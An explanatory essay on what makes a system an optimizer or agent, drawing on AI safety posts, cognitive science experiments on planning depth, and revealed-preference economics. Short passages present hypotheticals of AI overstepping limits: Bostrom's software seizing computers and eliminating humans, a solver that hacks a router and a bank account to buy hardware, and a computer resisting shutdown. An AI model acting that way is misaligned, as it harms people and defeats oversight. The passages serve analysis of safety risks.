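Joar Skalse, one of the 2019 paper's co-authors, argues in *Two senses of “optimizer”* that a system can solve formal optimization problems without steering its environment, and vice versa. Suppose someone connects a program that solves linear optimization problems to a simulated world, so that the program's outputs become actions there. Unless they design the connection cleverly, there is no reason to expect the actions to push that world in any particular direction.

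Skalse gives the example of a simple learning agent that keeps a table of situations and actions. The agent eventually pushes its environment in a consistent direction without running an optimization algorithm internally. The example works best if the table stores only the action to take in each situation. If the table instead stores a score for every action and the agent picks the highest, the agent performs a tiny search.

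He uses the distinction to criticise an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom considers software that is meant to be only a tool and searches for a solution to a user's problem. If its methods are sophisticated enough, it may also plan the search, deciding where to look first, which data to gather and how to use its computing power. A good plan makes it likely that the software will find a solution in time, so the software may find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating anything that might interrupt it, including humans.

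Skalse agrees that powerful software could optimize its own computation, but sees no explanation of why it would begin to optimize the world outside. A program could be excellent at dividing up its computing time without searching for ways to get more computers. He objects that the argument assumes a solver can turn into a system that steers, though he doesn't claim this could never happen.

The commenter who objected that every solver runs on a physical machine thought this understates the danger. They argued that a solver already optimizes its environment when it rearranges matter to produce an answer, and that keeping the effects inside the machine is an engineering problem that may go wrong.

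In the post, Skalse had answered a similar objection by describing two computers. Both solve linear problems, the first very quickly, but the second also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first might well be the better solver, so the difference between them isn't one of power. Another commenter added that a system can change its surroundings without optimizing them. A running computer, for example, warms the room but doesn't systematically bring about a particular temperature. If all the feedback comes from inside the computer, only states inside it count towards the score.

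The best case against Skalse is a commenter's story about a solver that chooses which program to run next by how soon each is likely to produce the answer. One candidate happens to send currents through the hardware that act as radio signals. It uses them to reach a nearby router, break into a bank account and order faster hardware, which then finds the answer sooner. This candidate scores best on speed, so the solver has changed the world in order to solve its problem. The commenter suggests preventing this by scoring candidates on a fixed estimate of their speed that better hardware can't improve.

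The story is far-fetched, but it shows what is missing from the argument about physical processes. For a solver to steer the world, its candidates must differ in their effects outside the computer, and those effects must change their scores. Running on a physical machine guarantees outside effects, but not that the score depends on them. Skalse says in his replies that this depends on the system's design. Training could also turn a network that begins as a mere solver into one that steers, by changing it from outside.

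A system can find a plan for the real world without carrying it out. One commenter imagined describing the world in a huge logical formula and using a solver to find actions that would achieve some goal. They first classed this as steering, but were inclined to call it solving if nobody carried out the actions. Jon is likewise a solver in the case where he spent an evening comparing all four savings plans, found the transfer best and did nothing.

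### Fresh answers and stored ones

A system that gives good answers without searching may rely on searches that took place earlier. Beren Millidge describes this possibility in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, which he wrote at the AI company Conjecture. He distinguishes *direct optimisation*, which computes the best answer afresh for each new situation, from *amortised optimisation*, which learns from a collection of situations and their solutions, then applies what it learned to new situations. "Amortised" refers to spreading the initial computation over many later uses.

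Some readers found the formulas in the post confusing, and one of them proposed a simpler version. In the notation used here, with $s$ for the situation, a direct optimizer gives the answer

$$x^*(s) = \arg\max_{x \in X} f(x, s),$$

which means the option $x$ with the highest score in that situation. An amortised optimizer gives the answer $h_{\hat\phi}(s)$, where $h$ is a function with adjustable settings $\phi$. Training chooses the settings in advance:

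$$\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\phi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,x)\sim D}\big[L(x, h_\phi(s))\big].$$

Here $D$ is the collection of solved cases and $L$ measures how far the function's answer is from the recorded solution. The formula still contains a search, but the search is over settings and finishes before the new situation arrives.

A financial adviser might need two hours to compare every savings plan for a client. If she spends 200 hours working through 100 practice cases, she can then recognise a suitable plan in a minute. After about 101 clients, the practice has saved more time than it took. But her quick judgements can only be as good as her practice cases and her ability to generalise from them. If a new kind of account comes on the market, she would miss it by relying on habit, even though a full comparison would include it.

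Millidge makes the same point by supposing that computing power is unlimited. A direct optimizer would then find the best solution to the problem. An amortised one would learn the best possible description of the solutions in its data, and if those were all mediocre, its answers would be too. A chess program that searches can play arbitrarily well given only the rules and enough computing power, while an amortised one would need to train on millions of games.

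Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, learned to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and its search uses both abilities to avoid examining hopeless lines of play. Millidge thinks people also combine them, relying on habit for familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and they have the energy.

He expects amortised systems to be safer, because their behaviour should stay close to the examples they learned from. Several readers doubted this, and one objected that almost anything can count as learning from examples, so the label guarantees little. A network trained on solved cases might also learn to search for the solutions, in which case amortised optimisation would have created a direct optimizer. The 2019 paper's term for such a network is "mesa-optimizer".

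*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives a small model of when such an optimizer would be worth creating. Suppose a training process has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend on a system that will face $N$ different situations, each of which needs its own way of acting. A system that can contribute $x$ bits of its own search in each situation costs $c(x)$ bits to produce. The training process spreads the rest of its bits over all the situations, so each situation receives a total of

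$$\frac{P - c(x)}{N} + x.$$

The bits from the system's own search aren't divided by $N$, because that search deals only with the situation at hand. Suppose that $P = 100$ and $c(x) = x^2$. With one situation, the best $x$ is only half a bit, and search adds almost nothing to the 100 bits that training could supply without it. With ten situations, the best $x$ is 5, which raises the total for each from 10 bits to 12.5. With twenty, the best $x$ is 10. All 100 bits from training then go toward the ability to search, and the total for each situation is 10 bits, compared with 5 without search.

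The paper describes this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, but it helps explain why plants might manage with fixed responses while animals in varied surroundings benefit from working out what to do. According to the paper, the results should also depend on which programs the training process favours. Search has an advantage if training favours short programs, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter than a list of every turn in one very long maze. If training favours fast programs instead, stored answers have the advantage.

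## How much people search before they act

Writers on learned optimizers usually use humans as their example. Evolution selected for offspring, and the people it produced search for ways to get many other things. But Matthew Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argues that humans clearly fail the 2019 definition, which requires searching for options that score high on an explicitly represented objective.

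According to Barnett, the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when it makes a decision, after heuristics, or quick rules of thumb, have ruled out the rest. He sees little reason to believe that the brain compares the remaining alternatives against an explicit objective. He offers no measurements to support these claims.

Barnett offers an analogy with a small neural network that plays a game with keys and chests. The network could be using a simple rule, such as following the wall until a key comes into view and then going to the key. An observer might think that it compares its possible moves and picks the one that will bring in the most keys, but the only selection happens at the last step, when the network takes the action with the largest output. Barnett suspects that people are similar. Describing them as optimizers works well from outside, but someone who could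 see how the brain makes a particular decision would have a better description.

### What counts as explicit

One commenter answered that the attackers of 11 September 2001 must have searched through possible plans for one that served their purpose. Barnett granted that a person who lists every available action in a spreadsheet, writes down the costs and picks the one with the lowest cost would meet the definition, and that terrorist organizations may deliberate this way a lot. He was thinking of more typical behaviour, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to people and working at a job. In reply to another comment, about people trying to get out of debt, he said that very little human optimization is explicit.

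This weakens the original claim. Mara is an optimizer by the 2019 definition when she compares four savings plans on paper, however she chooses her lunch. The dispute then is over how often people search and how much it matters when they do.

Whether people explicitly represent an objective is harder to settle. A commenter suggested that the connections of some neural network in the brain might encode an objective, and asked why it would have to be written in symbols to count. Barnett replied that "explicit" means one could easily extract the information. He predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

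Oddly, his reading implies that people could become optimizers without any change in their brains if neuroscientists invented a much better scanner. But he has a practical reason for it. Some researchers hope to make AI systems safer by finding the objective inside a trained network and checking that it is the right one. This method is much harder to use if the network has no clean objective to find, even if the network is dangerous.

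### Three prisoners

Another commenter thought that the proportion of behaviour that comes from explicit search was the wrong thing to look at, and illustrated this with three imaginary prisoners. Alice is obsessed with escaping. She eats, sleeps and makes friends only as far as it helps her escape, and she spends every free moment planning. Carol would walk through an open door if she found one, but she doesn't look for one. She reads, works and talks to people. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends about half of the remaining hour watching the guards and exploring the grounds, and the other half thinking hard about how to escape before he goes to sleep.

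Psychologically, Bob resembles Carol. They do the same things for the same reasons 96% of the time, while Alice is almost a cartoon. But a prison architect should put Bob with Alice. Suppose that the prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

so Carol will stay inside with a probability of 99.999%. This calculation is useless for Alice and Bob, because they will look for a way to make all five layers fail at once.

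Alice will probably find a plan sooner, but that may not matter much. If a good plan takes 200 hours and Alice works 16 hours a day, she will have one in under two weeks. Bob will have one in about seven months, which is still soon enough if he is serving ten years.

The commenter concluded that we should ask whether explicit search for a bad goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, rather than all of it. In reply, someone agreed that Bob is dangerous but pointed out that the definition still affects the remedy. A tool designed to find the objective of a pure optimizer might not work on a system like Bob, whose planning is mixed up with many other activities.

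The example seems right about search, and it applies to harmless goals too. Mara spent one evening in January comparing the four plans, but the transfer she chose ran for the rest of the year. Someone who measured only how much of her time she spent searching would miss most of the search's effect.

However, Bob doesn't maximise his chance of escape. He could improve it by giving up an hour of reading to work on his plan, but he prefers to read. So a person can search hard for ways to achieve an objective and still not maximise it, because the search takes up only a small part of their life.

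### Looking ahead in a board game

It is hard to measure how far ahead people plan. In most everyday decisions, nobody knows which options a person considered. Chess has clear rules, but it is so complex that researchers struggle to estimate how deeply a player has planned. Many laboratory tasks are too simple to require much planning.

Psychologists have studied a version of four-in-a-row played on a board with four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are quick to learn, but *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* puts the number of unfinished positions at about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$, too many for anyone to look through.

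Bas van Opheusden and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, fitted a computer model of planning to people's moves in this game. The model first gives each position a quick score by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth. In a simplified form, the score is

$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i \,\big(n_i^{\text{own}}(s) - n_i^{\text{opp}}(s)\big),$$

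where $n_i$ is the number of features of type $i$ that each player has in position $s$, and $w_i$ is the weight of that feature. If a line of three is worth 5 and a line of two is worth 1, a player with one of each, facing an opponent with two lines of two, has a score of 4.

The model then searches by scoring the position after each legal move, discarding moves that look much worse than the best one, and following the most promising line to consider the opponent's replies. If a reply is strong, the model lowers the score of the move that allowed it. It repeats these steps until it stops at random, with a probability fitted to the player. It also sometimes overlooks features, as people do.

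Van Opheusden and colleagues found that the fitted depth of search increased with expertise, both among people who practised in the laboratory and among a very large number who played on their phones. They also used the model to predict response times and eye movements, to check that it described more than people's choices.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* includes an expert model with settings taken from people who had played four-in-a-row for hours. The fitted search ran for an average of 636 rounds, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead.

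That is far more than three or four alternatives, but the comparison isn't quite fair to Barnett. The figure of 636 describes a program whose moves resemble the players' moves, and nobody has observed players having that many separate thoughts. The program also discards most legal moves after a quick check. A player might likewise glance at thirty squares and think ahead about only three. Whether that player considered three alternatives or thirty depends on whether a glance counts.

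Barnett's claim about heuristics is better supported. The model uses quick scores to choose which lines to follow and to value the position at the end of each line, because the search nearly always stops before the game ends. Without these scores, the model would have little basis for ranking the positions it considers. But the search also matters. The search depth that best fits people's moves differs between experts and beginners, which wouldn't happen if experts were only better at judging positions.

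The model might fit people's moves even if something other than search produces them. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* tested how much the model misses by comparing it with neural networks trained on nearly eleven million games. Such networks can pick up almost any regular pattern in people's moves, so when they predict a move that the model doesn't, that suggests the model lacks something. The comparison led to three additions to the model, including a simple bias in how people open the game. The improved model still relied on heuristic search, so the comparison gave no reason to abandon search as an explanation.

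In the study of ventromedial prefrontal lesions, patients with injuries to this region, low in the middle of the front of the brain, played four-in-a-row worse than other people. Fitting the planning model to the patients' play suggested that they searched less deeply and overlooked more features. Both differences fit what the model is supposed to measure, although patients who found the game tiring might also stop searching early.

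### New games and harder problems

People who have played one game for hours aren't typical decision-makers. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* studied how people think about games before they have any practice. Its experiments involved more than 1,000 people and 121 board games, almost all new to the players. Some people played a game for the first time, while others judged how fair or fun a game would be without having played it.

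A model called the Intuitive Gamer predicted their moves and judgments better than the expert model did. It simulates only a few games, using simple rules to choose moves that get closer to a win or block the opponent, and doesn't search deeply. This is close to Barnett's description of ordinary decisions. The simulations are still a kind of search, though a very small one, because they generate possible moves and compare how well those moves serve a goal.

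*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* suggests that how deeply people search depends on the problem as well as on practice. Participants had to collect gems in problems that required different planning depths, from 1 to 8. The researchers compared each person's initial plan, up to the first time they turned back, with the plans of eight programs that looked ahead by different amounts.

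In each of the eight groups of problems, the program that most often fit people's plans best was the one that searched only as deep as the problems required. This held from problems that needed a depth of 1 to problems that needed a depth of 8. People therefore seem to adjust how far they look ahead to suit the problem, although some individual plans matched other programs better.

People probably don't consider a fixed number of alternatives in every decision. Jon may spend no time on his savings and then plan eight steps ahead in a puzzle on the train. If he does, a general inability to search doesn't explain why he does nothing about his savings.

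### Stopping at a loss

People also have to decide which possibilities to leave out. With two options at every step, there are 256 possible sequences of eight moves, and thinking through them all would take too long. Leaving some of them out is called pruning.

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied how people prune. Participants planned sequences of moves, each of which won or lost a known amount, and aimed to finish with the highest total. A good sequence could begin with a loss if it led to a larger gain. Huys and colleagues found that people tended to stop evaluating a sequence as soon as they came to a large loss, without considering what came after it.

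They described this with a model in which a person may stop thinking at any step. The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\gamma)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate gain or loss, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is the probability of stopping there. The model has two values of $\gamma$, one for use after a large loss and one for use after anything else. If people prune at large losses, the first will be higher.

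Suppose one route loses 70 and then wins 140, for a total of 70, while another loses 20 and then wins 20, for a total of 0. A person who thinks both routes through will take the first. Now suppose the person stops thinking ahead with probability 0.8 after the large loss and 0.2 after the small one. On average, they will value the first route at $-70 + 0.2 \times 140 = -42$ and the second at $-20 + 0.8 \times 20 = -4$. If they choose by these values, they will take the second route and end up with 0 instead of 70.

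Huys and colleagues found more pruning than loss aversion could explain. Loss aversion is the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. In this example, doubling the weight of every loss makes the first route worth 0 and the second worth −20, so a loss-averse person who thought both routes through would still choose correctly. The pruning persisted even when it was overwhelmingly counterproductive, so the researchers call it Pavlovian, meaning a reflex that the loss itself sets off.

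*A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* repeated the test with about sixty people, half of them depressed. The two groups behaved alike, although earlier theories had suggested that depression would change how people prune. Both stopped considering sequences that began with large losses, even when continuing would have led to a better result.

Pruning supports part of Barnett's argument, because a crude rule can decide the outcome before any careful comparison. But a person can't prune a tree of possibilities without having started to build one, so the same experiments are evidence that people search. They also show how someone can search for the best result and miss it. If a savings account charged Mara 200 to join and paid her a bonus of 500 in November, she might stop considering it when she got to the fee and never count the bonus.

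### The two-step task

Many decisions involve no visible planning because the person has faced something similar before. *Models of morality* describes two ways the brain might evaluate such a choice. A *model-based* system looks ahead through a tree of actions and outcomes to find the actions that would lead to the best results. A *model-free* system relies on how well each action has turned out in the past. It needs much less computation, but it can go wrong when a usually bad action would have a good result, or the reverse. For instance, pushing a person has nearly always ended badly, so the system gives it a low value even when it would save someone's life.

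The distinction resembles the one between computing an answer afresh and using a stored one. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues (2011) designed a task that can distinguish the two. Seventeen people made a long series of two-step choices in a brain scanner. At the first step, a person picked one of two symbols, which we can call left and right. Left led to one pair of symbols, which we can call blue, 70% of the time and to a second pair, red, otherwise. Right had the opposite probabilities. At the second step, the person picked a symbol from the pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly, so people had to keep learning.

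The informative cases are those in which a person chooses left, arrives at the red pair by an unlikely transition, and wins. A model-free learner will be more likely to choose left again, because left has just led to a win. A model-based learner will be more likely to choose right, since right is the usual way to reach the red pair. If the red pair now seems to be worth 0.6 and the blue pair 0.4, then

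$$\text{left} = 0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.46, \qquad \text{right} = 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54.$$

Daw and colleagues found signs of both systems. A win made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been common. A mixture of the two systems best explained their choices, which fits Barnett's picture of a mind that plans a little and otherwise relies on what has worked before.

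Later research made the mixture less certain, because some of the apparent reliance on stored values may have been confusion about the task. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, argued that people who misunderstand the task can look partly model-free even though they are planning with a mistaken model of it. When they gave participants fuller instructions, through a story that explained the transitions, most choices became model-based.

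The task is also better for detecting search than for measuring how much of it people can do. It has only two steps, with two options at each, so even a participant who plans perfectly has very little to think about. It can't show whether the same person would compare four alternatives or forty when a decision required it.

### Habits and unwanted rewards

An older test checks whether people or animals keep doing something after they stop wanting its result. Suppose Jon buys a coffee on his way to work every day, then loses his taste for it. If he stops going to the café, he was going there for the coffee, but if he keeps buying cups he doesn't want, he is acting out of habit.

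In the standard *outcome devaluation* experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness, while the rat has no access to the lever. Finally, the rat gets to press the lever again, but no food comes out, so it can't learn that pressing is no longer worthwhile by pressing and getting the devalued food. It can press less only if it connects the lever with the food and the food with its new, lower value. Psychologists call the action *goal-directed* if the rat presses less, and a habit if it presses as before.

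Practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. In *Variations in the sensitivity of instrumental responding to reinforcer devaluation*, Christopher Adams (1982) found that after a food was devalued, rats that had earned it 100 times pressed the lever less, but rats that had earned it 500 times kept pressing.

In *Shifting the balance between goals and habits*, Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which they tried to produce the same effect in people. Longer training did not make people less sensitive to a reward's loss of value in any of the five. Those who had practised for longer could still stop when the reward was no longer worth having.

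This is evidence against the idea that repetition quickly makes human action automatic, but it doesn't show that people have no habits. A few days of pressing buttons may be too little practice to compare with years of buying coffee, and people in a laboratory pay attention to what they are doing. Time pressure can also reveal habits that people otherwise override. In *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) taught people to press particular keys in response to particular symbols and then changed some of the pairings. People who had practised for days pressed the correct new keys when they had time to prepare, but often pressed the old ones when they had to respond within a fraction of a second.

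A person can pass a devaluation test without the search that the 2019 definition requires. Jon could give up the café after considering only the option of staying away. So the results don't show how often people search, but they suggest that heuristics respond better to changes in value than the rule in Barnett's key-collecting network, which would go on collecting keys after they had become worthless.

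### An objective supplied by the experimenter

Barnett's claim that the brain contains no explicit objective is much harder to test. In four-in-a-row, the rules define winning. In the pruning experiments and the two-step task, the experimenters decided which outcomes earned money. The models assume that people have these objectives and estimate how they pursue them. If Mara played four-in-a-row against her six-year-old nephew and let him win, the model would classify her moves as blunders or signs of shallow planning.

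In an outcome devaluation experiment, a person who stops working for a reward they no longer want must have some current estimate of what it is worth. But having an estimate for coffee doesn't show that the person has a single function that ranks coffee, savings, paperwork and a sister's good opinion together. The brain might work out these values separately, as needed, and never combine them into a single objective that a scientist could extract.

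A commenter on Barnett's post pointed out that there are other ways to study goals. Neuroscientists can investigate the brain processes that seem to function as goals, and people experience their own goals and motives directly. Asking people about their goals is easier, but their answers are stated objectives, which can mislead as the heading on Mara's sheet of paper could.

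## Optimizers defined by whether a goal predicts their behaviour

People routinely predict one another's behaviour by guessing at objectives, even though nobody knows how to identify a person's objective by examining their brain. If Mara's sister thinks Mara is out of milk and wants some, she expects Mara to go to the shop.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett built a theory of mind on this practice. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance relies on the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The design stance assumes that the thing works as its makers intended, so an alarm clock will ring at the set time. The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, then predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those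 beliefs. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs and desires, whatever its insides are like.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three examples to show when it is useful to predict a system's behaviour from a goal. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which the goal of reaching the ground wouldn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The part of AlphaGo that suggests moves can play Go at a high level even without search, so it needn't be an optimizer by the 2019 definition. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

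### A robot that twitches

The trouble is that one can invent a goal to fit anything. Take any system, and let $\pi$ be its *policy*, the rule that gives its action in each situation. Now define a utility function over whole histories $h$:

$$u(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ gives,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The system maximises $u$ whatever it does. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of a robot that constantly twitches. If histories full of twitching have utility 1 and all others have 0, the robot maximises utility perfectly, though nobody would say it is pursuing a goal.

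Shah was objecting to an argument about powerful AI. The argument starts from coherence theorems, such as the one that derives a utility function from consistent preferences over gambles, and from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose Jon prefers the transfer to the reminder, the reminder to no change, and no change to the transfer, and will pay 10 for each switch to a plan he prefers. Starting from the transfer, he pays to switch to no change, then to the reminder, then back to the transfer, which leaves him with his original plan and 30 less. A very capable AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it would act as if it were maximising expected utility. Some people conclude that it would pursue goals in the world.

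Shah accepts the theorems but rejects the conclusion, because the theorems don't limit what the utility function can be about. Nobody can exploit the twitching robot, since no trade leaves it worse off by its own measure as long as it can keep twitching. Even Jon's expensive circle of switches is coherent if his utility function covers whole histories and ranks those with the most switching highest.

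Katja Grace, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agreed that coherence doesn't logically imply goal-directedness, but argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences about outcomes does worse by its own standards, which gives it a reason to resolve the inconsistencies. An agent that keeps doing this should become more goal-directed.

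The two positions seem compatible. If Jon cares about money at all, noticing the missing 30 might make him settle on one plan, whereas the robot has no loss to notice. Coherence can sharpen an agent's existing concern for the world but can't create it. "This system maximises some utility function" is still true of every system until someone restricts which functions count.

### Two trips to the greengrocer

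Economists introduce a restriction by inferring people's preferences from what they buy at different prices, an approach called *revealed preference* that Paul Samuelson began in the 1930s. In the standard form of the theory, the utility function depends only on the quantities bought, stays the same between purchases, and rises with the quantity of each good.

Suppose a shopper makes two trips to buy apples and pears. Apples cost 1 and pears cost 2 on the first trip, and apples cost 2 and pears cost 1 on the second. The notation (1,2) means one apple and two pears.

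| Prices | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) | Shopper buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 5 | 4 | (1,2) |
| (2,1) | 4 | 5 | (2,1) |

On the first trip the shopper spent 5 on (1,2). They could have bought (2,1) for 4 and spent the remaining 1 on more fruit, so if they were maximising, $u(1,2)$ must be greater than $u(2,1)$. On the second trip they paid 5 for (2,1) when (1,2) cost only 4, so $u(2,1)$ must be greater than $u(1,2)$. No utility function that rises with both goods fits both choices. A function that gave every bundle the same value would fit them, which is why economists need the assumption that more is better.

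With more purchases, a contradiction can run through a longer chain. If $p_i$ are the prices at which someone bought the bundle $x_i$, then $x_i$ is *revealed preferred* to $x_j$ whenever

$$p_i \cdot x_i \ge p_i \cdot x_j,$$

which means that $x_j$ cost no more than the bundle they chose. The purchases are consistent if, whenever a chain of such comparisons leads from one bundle to another, the first bundle was never strictly cheaper at the time they bought the second. Sydney Afriat proved in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1967) that a finite list of purchases is consistent in this sense exactly when some utility function that rises with every good fits all of them.

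His proof also shows how to build the function. Suppose the shopper had made the cheaper purchase on each trip, (2,1) at prices (1,2) and (1,2) at prices (2,1), spending 4 each time. For $x$ apples and $y$ pears, one function that fits is

$$u(x,y) = \min(x + 2y,\; 2x + y).$$

On the first trip, $x+2y$ is the cost of the fruit, so nothing within a budget of 4 can have a utility above 4, and (2,1) has a utility of exactly 4. The same holds for (1,2) on the second trip. The shopper's purchases therefore maximise this function within the budget, even if the shopper never thought of it.

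Few people are perfectly consistent, so Afriat also proposed a measure of how far they fall short. His *efficiency index* is the largest number $e$, up to 1, for which the contradictions disappear when we count $x_j$ as an affordable alternative to $x_i$ only if

$$p_i \cdot x_j \le e\,(p_i \cdot x_i).$$

In the first version of the example, each purchase cost 5 and the rejected bundle cost 4. If we shrink both budgets by a fifth, the rejected bundle is no longer strictly cheaper, and the shopper could be indifferent between the two bundles. The index is $4/5 = 0.8$, which roughly means the shopper wasted up to 20% of their money by the standard of any single utility function.

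### Consistency in Dutch households

Syngjoo Choi and colleagues (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran this test on 1,182 adults from a panel of Dutch households. Each participant divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at prices that changed each round. They knew that only one account would pay out, with a 50% chance for each.

The average index was 0.88, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average before the contradictions disappeared. Simulated participants who chose at random scored much lower. Younger people, men, and people with more education or higher incomes were more consistent. Participants whose index was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19% more household wealth, and this held after the researchers adjusted for many other differences between households. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the experiment, though it doesn't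 establish that consistent choices made people richer.

Most of these people came fairly close to maximising some utility function, though possibly an odd one. A participant who put everything into the first account every time would score a perfect 1, because "get as much as possible in the first account" fits all 25 choices. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first was more expensive, the same money would have bought a better gamble in the second. Choi and colleagues therefore calculated a second, stricter score, which also penalised choices that made sense only if one account was more valuable than the other.

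A test can also be too easy to pass. If prices stay at (1,2) and only the shopper's income changes, the purchases can't be inconsistent, however carelessly the shopper chooses. Inconsistency can appear only if the budgets cross, as they do in the greengrocer example, so that the shopper could have afforded each bundle when buying the other. Consistency over 25 budgets also doesn't show whether people do what they claim to want. Jon could score 1 in the experiment and still save nothing, since nobody checked his choices against his stated objective.

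### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues, at the AI company DeepMind and several universities, have tried to turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They imagine watching a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and they compare two kinds of explanation for its moves.

A *device* reacts to the square in front of it and its own last move. These have 24 possible combinations, and the device has a usual response to each. An *agent* tries to reach one of the balloons. To predict its moves, the observer works out the best moves towards each balloon from every square, then assumes the agent makes a best move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other move with probability $\varepsilon$. Since the observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ or the goal, the calculation averages over the possible values of both. It also averages over the possible devices.

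The result is two numbers, $M_g$ for the probability of the observed moves if the triangle is an agent and $M_d$ for their probability if it is a device. If both were equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{moves}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

The experimenters steered the triangle along various paths. The odds below follow from the probabilities they reported.

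| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The long detour still looks like an agent's path, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. The random path fits both explanations badly, but the method includes no third option.

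On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. A model in which agents never change their goals predicted this worse than the device model did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent model predicted the path much better than the device model. People often change their minds too, so someone who saves until June and then spends everything on a wedding may look aimless to an observer who looks for a single goal for the whole year.

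The same reasoning could apply to Mara. Suppose that either she picks the best savings plan each year or she repeats last year's plan, with a 10% chance of doing something else in both cases. As long as last year's plan is still the best, her choice can't help us decide between the two hypotheses. Then one year another of the four plans becomes the best, and she switches to it. The probability of this switch was 0.9 under the first hypothesis and a third of 0.1 under the second, so this one choice favours the first by 27 to 1.

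The answer depends on the observer's initial assumptions, which is why the paper calls its definition relative. Agents can be hard to distinguish from devices if the observer considers every computable device and prefers those with short programs. A device's program can combine a general routine for pursuing goals with a particular goal, so its description never needs to be much longer than that of the routine and the goal together. Penalising programs that take a long time to run reduces this problem.

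### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues raise two objections to this method in *Discovering Agents* (2022). First, if a system makes just one choice between two options, its behaviour is so simple that no goal could make the description much shorter. Second, the method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could seem to have the goal of stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

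They propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Their example is a mouse standing on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

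$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7,$$

and if it goes left, the chance is 0.3.

The first step is to change one fact about the world, let the mouse learn of the change, and see whether its policy changes too. If the cheese is now on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. It will also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four.

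The second step distinguishes what the mouse wants from what is only useful as a means. The experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, for instance by handing out cheese at random. If the mouse then stops responding to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The mouse would still respond to changes in the cheese even if nothing further depended on the cheese, which shows that the mouse wants the cheese itself.

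Finally, the experimenter checks that the mouse adapts because of the consequences of its choice. If that choice no longer affects where the mouse ends up, moving the cheese should no longer change its policy. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this kind of procedure correctly identifies which parts of a system are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

The results for machines are less intuitive. If someone replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, so the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. The same is true of most policies from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The finished policy is fixed, but training would have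 produced a different one in a different world. Mara's default enrolment in a savings plan is similar, because it wouldn't adapt to a change, although the personnel office would.

This is a good way to investigate people's stated objectives. Jon's bank could let him set up the transfer with one phone call instead of paperwork, while the amount saved stayed the same. If he then signed up at once, the paperwork probably had a lot to do with his earlier choice. The bank could instead keep the paperwork and double the interest. If Jon knew about it and did nothing, the case for "he wants to save as much as possible" would be weaker.

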